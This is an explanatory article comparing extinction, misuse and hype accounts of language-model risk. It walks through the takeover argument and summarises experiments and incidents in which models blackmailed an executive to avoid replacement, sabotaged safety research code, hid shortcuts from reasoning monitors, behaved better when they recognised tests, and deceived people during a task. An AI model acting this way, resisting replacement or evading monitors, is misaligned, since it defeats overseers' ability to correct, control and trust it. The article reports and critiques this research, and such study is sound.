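# Competing accounts of large language model risk: extinction, misuse and commercial hype

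## What are the three accounts of language model risk?

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The people who build, study and criticise them disagree about what danger they pose. Some think more advanced versions could escape human control and kill everyone. Others worry mainly that people will misuse the models. Many critics think the talk of extinction is part of the companies' marketing. The dispute became public in the spring of 2023. It returned to the front pages in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI firms of "gambling with our lives" (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

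### Language models and agents

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers split text into word fragments, called tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To train the model, they run it over a large body of text and penalize each prediction by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over the whole body of text. Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about chemistry into the model. It learns any it has through these small adjustments, which is one reason its builders cannot look up what it will do.

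At this stage the model continues text and is not much good at answering questions, so developers train it further, a step they call post-training. They reinforce answers that human raters prefer. They also give the model problems with checkable solutions, in mathematics or programming for example, and reinforce successful attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, attributes a growing share of recent improvement to post-training techniques. The phrase "next-word predictor", which is common in arguments about risk, is a fair description of the first stage of training but leaves out post-training.

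A model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as a browser or a code runner. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. This changes the risk because an agent's bad command takes effect without a person having to act on it, as they would with a chatbot's bad answer.

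### The existential, misuse and hype accounts

On the existential account, advanced AI built from language models could kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's control over its future. The usual reason given is misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky defend this view in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Constantin reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) applies "existential" to any outcome from which humanity could never recover its full potential, including a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

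On the misuse account, the chief danger is what people and institutions do with models, whether maliciously or carelessly. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that any harm one might fear from a rogue AI is far more likely to come first from a "rogue human" with AI's help. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) focused more on carelessness. One of their examples is the news site CNET, which used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

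According to the hype account, warnings of extreme danger mainly serve to sell AI, attract capital or shape regulation. Brian Merchant made this case early and in full in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023). The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, a researcher on the social effects of AI, wrote in Scientific American that the labs' reports steer regulators toward imaginary scenarios, and they extended their criticism to AI products generally in *The AI Con*. Marx (2026) recently argued for the hype account in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, which the news outlet Zeteo paired with an opposing essay by Soares.

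Soares and Lazar make claims about what AI, or people equipped with it, will do, whereas Merchant makes a claim about why Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, talks the way he does. These claims are compatible, because Altman could be talking up a danger for profit even if the danger is real.

### The two statements of 2023

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, released the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The letter combined worries about machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and loss of control of civilisation. Elon Musk and Bengio were among its eventual 31,810 signatories.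 Executives of the major AI companies did not sign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023).

Two months later the executives did sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the San Francisco nonprofit published on 30 May. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers that threaten whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told *MIT Technology Review*, in an article that Low (2023) reposted, that the statement uses the unambiguous word "extinction" because "existential risk" can mean many things to many people.

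Altman signed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) counted three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, among the signatories, and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. Other signatories had no AI product to sell, such as the climate scientist Alan Robock and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, so a marketing explanation that fits Altman does not obviously fit them. But the sentence committed nobody to anything, whereas a six-month halt would have cost OpenAI a good deal.

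Critics accused the pause letter of hype within days of its publication. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's sensible requests, such as watermarks for synthetic media. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. Their co-author Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's story about AI benefited the institute's supporters. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* identified the Musk Foundation as a major donor to the institute. Kapoor and Narayanan called the letter "criti-hype", a word for criticism that repeats a vendor's inflated claims.

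The extinction statement drew the same response on the day it appeared. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The article also quoted the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who compared the people issuing such warnings to a bluffing street fighter who shouts "hold me back!" The longer passage in CXOToday's *Advanced AI and Extinction Risk* shows that Rushkoff was writing about the six-month pause letter. That weakens the comparison somewhat, because the executives whose companies had the most capable models did not sign that letter. The comparison fits the May statement better. Rushkoff also judged motives less harshly than the comparison suggests, telling Popular Science that most of the people issuing the warnings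 "mean well."

The critics also disagreed about what the companies stood to gain. Merchant thought they would gain customers, especially large corporations. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected that they wanted a say in how governments wrote the rules, the Los Angeles Times reported. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 *Nature* editorial reproduced by the AI Now Institute, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. The last two explanations are hard to reconcile unless the companies want weak rules that they helped to draft.

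### Four questions in one dispute

Much of the confusion in these exchanges comes from treating four questions as one: how capable the models are, how large the danger is, which harms deserve attention first, and what motivates the speaker.

People can disagree about capability in good faith because they have seen different things. Axios' *The AI twilight zone*, published in September 2026, contrasts a manager who uses AI for searches and better emails with an Anthropic employee who spends all day with rapidly improving models, some of them weeks from release. But agreeing on capability would not settle how large the danger is, because a very capable model might be safe and a mediocre one can do damage if a company connects it to private data. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in 2023 that attackers could already exploit such systems without any large advance in the models' capabilities.

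Priority is a separate question, since a smaller harm happening now may deserve next year's budget more than a larger one that may never come. The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) grants that misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, would be extremely dangerous, but still ranks present problems first. That ranking relies on the claim that AI agents were nowhere near doing research at the level of an ordinary technician, so plenty of time remained. That claim is now out of date, and the ranking needs other support. Lazar and colleagues offered an argument that depends less on timing. They asked why anyone should trust society to manage the risks of future AI if it will not do the hard work on the harms already here. Hendrycks answered critics of this kind that it would be just as reckless to attend only to present harms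 as to ignore them.

Knowing a speaker's motives helps a listener decide how far to trust a claim, but it does not show whether the claim is true. The same test has to apply to everyone. Brookings, for example, discloses that Meta is an unrestricted donor and says that donations do not influence its authors' findings. That funding is relevant to a Brookings commentary that plays down the urgency of extreme risk, but it does not refute the commentary's arguments.

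People combine the answers to these separate questions quite freely. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed the extinction statement and had also told the *New York Times* that it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things. Coxon insisted that the 2026 warnings were not a marketing stunt. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, replied in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the risks can be real and so can the rewards of a trillion-dollar share offering. A customer may reason that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can also handle office email. Serazio calls such warnings part of the sale, "intentional or not", so he does not dispute the sincerity of the people giving them. The essay argues only that profit and danger are compatible, not that the risks are real.

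The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus combines these accounts differently. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the prediction of human extinction by 2030 and doubts that anyone has explained how a superintelligent machine would get from motive to killing every human. He accepts that many people at the AI companies believe their own warnings, but he objects that a decade of such talk has made the companies richer and more powerful, and he considers that concentration of power dangerous in itself.

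In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport denies that OpenAI or Anthropic can build superintelligence, but he argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way. On this view, the companies would be safer if their talk of superintelligence were only marketing. His example of such damage is the 2026 hacking of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, which he blames on reckless OpenAI experiments with agents.

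### Other ways of dividing the field

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, divide the debate differently, into proponents of existential risk, accelerationists who want AI development unrestricted, and critical scholars who stress present harms such as surveillance, bias and exploited labour. They analysed one manifesto-like text for each group: a problem statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*; and DAIR's research philosophy. They found that all three texts present the future as almost fixed unless readers adopt the proposed remedy.

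Oldenburg and Papyshev sorted groups by how each assesses risk, so the hype account, which is a claim about speakers, has no group of its own. Their critical scholars hold parts of both the hype and misuse accounts. The accelerationists do not fit any of the three accounts of danger, since Andreessen sees the danger in regulation and stagnation, but an investor can also have a financial stake in the claim that AI is *safe*. Because a single text represents each group, the contrasts look sharper than they are among real people. For example, the institute's unqualified prediction that superintelligence "will be able to destroy us" also has to represent Hubinger's odds of somewhat over one in ten.

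Neither division has an obvious place for a terrorist who uses a model to make a bioweapon. The case fits the misuse account because a person does the killing, but it could also lead to the extinction that the existential account is about. Grey and Segerie deal with this by classifying each risk twice, by cause and by severity. The causes are misuse, misalignment and "systemic" effects that no single actor intends. Severity ranges from harm to individuals, through catastrophes that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, to losses from which humanity never recovers. An engineered pandemic is then misuse by cause, and its severity depends on how many people live and whether civilisation survives.

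The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise classifies biological and chemical risks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. The Center for AI Safety listed both AI-designed chemical weapons and AI systems beyond human control among its concerns, so people who signed its statement could have had either in mind. Those worried about weapons would want developers to build models that refuse to help a terrorist, while those worried about loss of control would want models that people can still correct or shut down.

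## How could a language model come to threaten human survival?

Most people who hold the existential account rely on some version of the same four premises:

1. Training rewards a model's behaviour and does not write a goal into it, so a model can score well while pursuing something its developers did not intend.
2. Models will keep getting more capable, until some of them plan and act better than people in most domains.
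3. A capable agent with the wrong goal gains by acquiring resources and avoiding correction, almost whatever the goal is.
4. People may be unable to stop such an agent once it works against them.

Here, a model has a goal if it reliably steers towards some result from many different starting points, as a chess program steers towards checkmate. It can have a goal in this sense without being conscious or wishing anyone harm.

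All four premises must hold for this route to end in disaster, so the probability of that outcome is the product of the premises' probabilities, each conditional on the premises before it. Two people can find every premise plausible and still differ tenfold on the conclusion, since giving each premise 90 percent yields 66 percent overall, while giving each 50 percent yields about 6 percent. There may be other routes to disaster, which this calculation doesn't cover.

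### Training rewards behaviour

Suppose that in post-training, developers reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. A model that aims to write working programs and one that aims to pass the tests will both earn the reward, so training favours neither aim until the model comes across a way to pass the tests with a broken program. From then on, training favours the aim of passing the tests.

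This problem is central to Paul Christiano's case. He helped invent the technique of training models on human ratings, once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported on the lectures he gave in Toronto that November alongside Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano and Hinton both consider training on human ratings a temporary fix, because it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping anyone.

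*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. This was one run, and it does not show that the model planned to deceive anyone. But a developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the training had worked much better than it had.

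Cheating on one kind of task would be more dangerous if it changed how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in environments from Anthropic's real training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. When they changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable, the model kept cheating but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

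Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offers a psychological explanation for this in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that the model decided it must be a "bad person" after cheating against instructions. The effect of the new instructions fits that explanation, but the experiment measured only behaviour, and other mechanisms might fit too.

If bad behaviour can spread from one task to others, good behaviour might too. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that it sometimes does. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful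 because it raised scores on that test but not in separate audits.

People at Anthropic interpret this record differently. In January Amodei wrote that training at the level of character and identity "generalizes well". In December Jack Lindsey, writing for the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

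Training can leave a gap between what developers reward and what a model ends up pursuing, but it is less clear that the gap has to be dangerous. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) disputes a central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. On this view, developers do not have to reproduce human values in a machine, but they do need it to behave well in situations where bad behaviour would be catastrophic. That is a much easier target, though developers cannot rehearse some of those situations, such as a real opportunity to seize power. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic but wrote the essay before he joined, as he notes in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025).

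### Capability keeps rising

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, set out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view in *The Problem*. They see no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Their main example is the board game Go, where AI went within about a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

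Go is a favourable example because its fixed rules and definite winner let a program play against itself millions of times and learn exactly how each game ended. Nobody can practise running a government that way. Christiano's answer, as Patel (2026) summarises it in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, is that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave humans very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

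The threat could also come from many copies of a model rather than a single machine. Amodei asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of one model, each more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields. The copies would work separately or together, at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.

The premise would fail if a shortage of chips, electricity, money or ideas halted progress below the dangerous level, but it does not require a sudden leap. Christiano's worry about the next year depends on AI speeding up AI research, according to the passages quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Slower progress could still reach the dangerous level later.

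### Resources and correction

If people switch an agent off or retrain it, it will achieve little of what it was pursuing. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any task. An agent that chooses its actions by their results therefore has a reason to resist correction and gather resources, even if its goal is as ordinary as finishing a software project.

An agent does better by resisting correction only if its chance of winning is high enough. Let *a* be how much of its goal the agent expects to achieve if it accepts correction, *b* how much it expects to achieve if it resists and wins, and *s* its chance of winning. Assuming that a failed attempt achieves nothing, resisting is better when *s* × *b* is greater than *a*, which means *s* is greater than *a*/*b*. If *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.9, that threshold is about 6 percent. Below the threshold, a disloyal agent acts just like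 a loyal one, so people who accept this reasoning are only partly reassured by models' good behavior so far.

The calculation applies only to an agent that ranks its options purely by results, and Amodei doubts that language models are like that. He argues that they learn a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text, and that post-training mostly selects among them. Post-training can also teach a model *how* to do a task, so that it doesn't work out its methods from the goal alone. A model that had learned to be honest in this way would never make the calculation.

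Defenders of the stronger argument reply that the number and variety of an agent's goals make no difference, because resources are as useful for many goals as for one. They also expect training on long, difficult tasks to push models towards whatever methods succeed. Neither side can prove its case from first principles, because the answer depends on what training does to a particular model.

Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the predicted behaviour in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is about to replace it and that the executive is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other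 ways to avoid replacement.

Christiano's example in Toronto came from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. According to Field, a Claude agent found people in the way of its task, deceived them and hid what it had done. The agent was trying to succeed at an assigned challenge, which fits the premise about obstacles but is far from an ambition to rule. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei (2026) gives this incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as one of two reasons for slowing AI development.

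### Why people might fail to stop it

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth, as humans do now. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano's comparison that anyone who tried to stop these systems, even Donald Trump, would have as little effect as one person trying to stop the US military.

Companies test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, but good results may overstate how well a model will behave in use, because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. When researchers altered the internal state of a test model so that it treated an evaluation as real, it behaved worse. Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that the scenario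 was real, compared with 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was in a test.

*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's explanation of why a company or government might fail to act even after noticing something wrong. An AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government then tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether AI was the problem or whether officials and companies were abusing it. Developers also tell themselves that a rival will go ahead if they stop. Christiano proposes slowing down now, by not training "bigger, smarter models", until people have the means to slow down later.

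He also worries about theft. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reported his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies paused because a model looked dangerous, someone could steal the model, or the methods behind it, and continue the work.

One common reply to this premise is that software has no body. Amodei answers that it could take control of existing robots and vehicles, and that people already get a lot done through others they have never met. Another common reply is that many AI systems would keep each other in check, as people do. Amodei is not convinced, because companies share training techniques, which could fail everywhere at once. The systems might even all derive from a handful of base models.

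This premise depends more than the others on what people decide to do. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, though he admits that few share his view. Governments control land, power stations and chip exports, and an early, clumsy attempt by an AI system could frighten them into acting.

Even a successful takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. In the passage that Wells quotes, Christiano calls it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if nobody could keep the environment habitable. He considers the loss of human self-determination a terrible outcome even if people survive. Wells makes a stronger claim in a subheading, that AI will probably kill "most of us". Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, which could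 be true even if each of them was more likely to die of something else.

### Four versions of the argument

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues write in *The Problem* that human extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. An observer who knew only what evolution had rewarded could hardly have predicted that. By the same reasoning, a trained AI could have almost any goals, and very few of the possibilities would allow humans to survive.

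The comparison with evolution shows that a system's motives can differ from what it was rewarded for, but it is a weaker guide to how much they will differ. Evolution had no developers to inspect the results, change the rewards and try again, and it did not start from a large library of human writing. Carlsmith's point also applies here, because a model with odd tastes could still behave harmlessly.

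In January, Amodei rejected the view that such a threat is inevitable. He wrote that the pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and that people who do not build AI every day underestimate how often tidy stories about it turn out wrong. He argued instead that training gives models many unwanted behaviours, from flattery to blackmail, and that some of these will be persistent, coherent and destructive. In one of his examples, a model trained on many stories about AI rebellions comes to expect that it will rebel too. In another, a model concludes that it is in a video game where the way to win is to defeat all the other players.

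This version assumes less, because it does not require models to seek power for its own sake, and its conclusion is weaker. Amodei called misalignment a real risk with "a measurable probability" and thought humanity's odds were good if people acted carefully. He also said stronger action would require stronger evidence of imminent danger than anyone then had. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he thought there was enough evidence to slow down. Someone who thought disaster was certain or impossible would have had less reason to change position during those eight months.

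Christiano's version falls between the other two. He starts from the fact that researchers already see models learning to game their grading, and asks what happens when the graders can no longer follow the work. According to Patel, he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

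He is also unusually willing to give numbers. He told Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and well above 10 percent if developers continued without precautions. In Toronto he had called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. These figures are consistent, since an even chance over three years corresponds to a constant risk of about 21 percent a year (0.79 cubed is roughly a half). But they are one person's judgement, not the result of a formula. Constantin reports that hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems, in about a month, helped to change his view. The change was mainly in the timing. Mowshowitz, who shares his concern, remarks that he might have described much the same danger in 2016.

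Kulveit and colleagues describe a different route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these systems needed people to function. Employers needed workers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to care what people want, and those that keep humans in place for sentimental reasons lose out to competitors. For example, a government that raises most of its revenue from automated firms can ignore its citizens more easily than one that depends on taxing their wages.

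This could happen without any AI rebelling, even if models were perfectly obedient. *Toronto AI Safety Meetup* (2025), the notes of a talk based on the paper, sets aside the standard story in which AI systems seek influence at people's expense. It describes how people could still lose when those who already have influence use AI. The talk imagined people becoming managers of AI or doing make-work, while finding it harder to tell what is going on.

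Because the process is slow, people would have time to notice it, and they would begin with votes, property and the law on their side. They could tax automated firms and share the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would fail to use these powers while they still had them because the economy, the state and the culture would decline together, so people could not use one to repair the others. That is possible, but it is a prediction about politics, and laboratory experiments on a model can do little to test it.

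### Do the experiments show what they seem to show?

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, criticised research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers reported remarkable conversations, but later analysis of video recordings showed that a chimpanzee called Nim had mostly been responding to his teachers' cues. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same habits in scheming research: striking anecdotes, few control conditions, vague theories, and words like "wants" and "pretends" where plainer descriptions would do.

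A particular worry is that the model might be role-playing. Language models continue the text they receive in a fitting way, and blackmail is an obvious next step in a story about an AI that faces replacement and discovers an executive's secret.

Amodei replies that real training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only in hindsight. The experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues gives this some support, because they used environments from Anthropic's real training, although they did teach the model about the cheats beforehand. Even a model that is only playing a villain can do harm if it has access to email, because the victim still receives the message.

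The experiments are good evidence that models can resort to blackmail, but the critics are right that they are poor evidence of how often models will do so in ordinary office use. The 96 percent rate comes from a scenario with few other ways out, and the gap between 55 and 6.5 percent in the blackmail study shows how strongly the result can vary with how the model interprets the situation.

### Hidden assumptions and missing evidence

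In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two databases in September 2024 and analysed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found that many of the papers define AI by its competition with humans and treat success at games and benchmarks as progress towards general intelligence. A considerable share link loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy without showing how a machine would acquire them. They also found that papers switch from "AI" to "artificial general intelligence" without defining the latter, and attach precise numbers to events nobody knows how to predict. Almost none discuss the chips, money and politics on which any future AI depends.

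Some of this criticism does not affect the four premises. An agent can resist being switched off without being conscious, just as a chess program can defend its king without fearing anything. The complaint about numbers is fair, and it applies to Christiano's percentages as much as to anything in the review. The complaint about material limits is also fair, because the premise of rising capability depends on factories and budgets as well as algorithms. People who make the argument should say which limits they expect to hold and when.

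Bareis and colleagues go further in their conclusion, calling these futures speculative "wishful-worries" rather than plausible trajectories that policymakers must prioritise. But their review shows only that many authors failed to defend their assumptions, not that the assumptions are false. The search also came before most of the experiments described above, and it excluded books, essays and lectures, where much of the case appears. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases do not cover every scientific view in the field.

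El Louadi (2025) objects more directly in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody has observed any step in the argument, which he describes as a chain from an intelligence explosion through superintelligence to lethal misalignment. He writes that sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the first step, the record contains "exactly zero instances". He thinks so long an absence should make people more sceptical, by Bayes' rule.

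Sixty years without an intelligence explosion are very weak evidence against Good's theory. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies their prior odds by the probability of the observation if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. Good's theory was about machines that could design better machines than people can. Before such machines existed, believers and sceptics alike would have expected no explosion, so the ratio is close to one and the odds barely change. The absence does count against anyone who predicted an early date. It would also count heavily against the theory if AI took over most AI research and progress then failed to speed up.

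El Louadi also points to flattery, since a model that tells users what they want to hear seems too deferential to plot against them. But flattery is what one would expect if training rewards approval, so it supports the premise that what training rewards can differ from what developers intend. He also says that rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude every year, which would be strong evidence against the argument, but he gives no figures. His figures on slowing progress come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which annual gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but gains on any exam have to shrink as scores approach full marks.

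Part of El Louadi's November 2025 article is now out of date. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry. El Louadi's argument about lethal misalignment is stronger. The misbehaviour in these experiments and evaluations killed nobody, and predicting human extinction from it is still an extrapolation.

### What would count against the argument?

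If a disloyal model would behave well until it could win, good behaviour is as consistent with the existential argument as bad behaviour is. Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Sceptics will find the lack of sabotage reassuring, but those who accept the existential argument can reply that the model may have recognised the tests. More tests of the same kind will not settle this disagreement.

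Researchers might be able to check whether a model behaves well for the right reasons by looking inside it. If they could read its goals from its internal activity, they would not have to infer them from its behaviour. Amodei compares this to opening a watch that still keeps time to look for worn parts. Anthropic already uses such methods to audit models before release. In December 2026, however, Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. His team had made better progress with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic has started to build monitors on these tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

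## How much do language models help people who mean harm?

A model with no hidden goals, which does exactly what its user asks, is still dangerous if the user wants to rob or poison people. The misuse account depends on how much more dangerous the model makes that user. Grey and Segerie argue that with AI, one motivated person could do what once took a team of experts. Sceptics reply that getting information was never the hard part of causing harm. By the end of 2026, there was enough evidence to say that each side is right about some kinds of misuse.

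### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available tools. Marginal risk is the extra harm this causes across everyone who tries, beyond what search engines, textbooks and existing software already allow. If a chatbot repeats something a search engine would have found in ten seconds, the uplift is close to zero, even if the answer looks alarming.

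Suppose *N* people attempt an attack, and each succeeds with probability *p* without the model and *q* with it. The model then adds *N* × (*q* − *p*) expected successes. If 1,000 people try, and a model raises each one's chance from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, expected successes rise from one to five. These numbers are invented, as are the others in this table:

| People who try | Chance without model | Chance with model | Expected successes without | Expected successes with |
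|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 20.4% | 200 | 204 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 100 | 500 |

A claim that a model makes an attack five times as likely to succeed means little without the baseline success rate. Per 1,000 attempts, a fivefold increase adds four successes when the baseline is 0.1 percent and 400 when it is 10 percent. A rise of 0.4 percentage points adds four successes at any baseline, but few people will notice four more if 200 attacks already succeed.

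For an attack that could kill thousands, the chance that anyone succeeds may be the more useful figure. If the attempts are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The model in the example raises it from 63 to 99 percent with 1,000 attempts, and from 1 to 5 percent with ten. A model can also increase the number of attempts, because people who would have given up early may carry on if it makes the task look feasible. If 3,000 people tried instead of 1,000, the expected number of successes with the model would be 15.

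The result also depends on what the model is compared with. If a rival's model already raises each person's chance of success to 0.4 percent, a company that releases a model raising it to 0.5 percent adds one expected success rather than four. Every company could truthfully call its own contribution small while the total number of expected successes kept rising.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers eight months of investigations, defines uplift more broadly, as how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of the harm someone caused. This definition suits crimes where the attacker would have succeeded without AI but against fewer victims. It also makes uplift harder to measure, because Anthropic can see what a criminal did with Claude but has to guess what they would have done without it. A trial with a control group avoids the guesswork,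 but researchers can only run one on a harmless substitute for the crime.

### Biology

The best evidence on novices comes from such a trial. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use only the ordinary internet. The others could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Neither group got a protocol or any human guidance.

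Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). In one of the three tasks, growing cells, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people reached the step with models than without. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that models reduce success, to 2.62.

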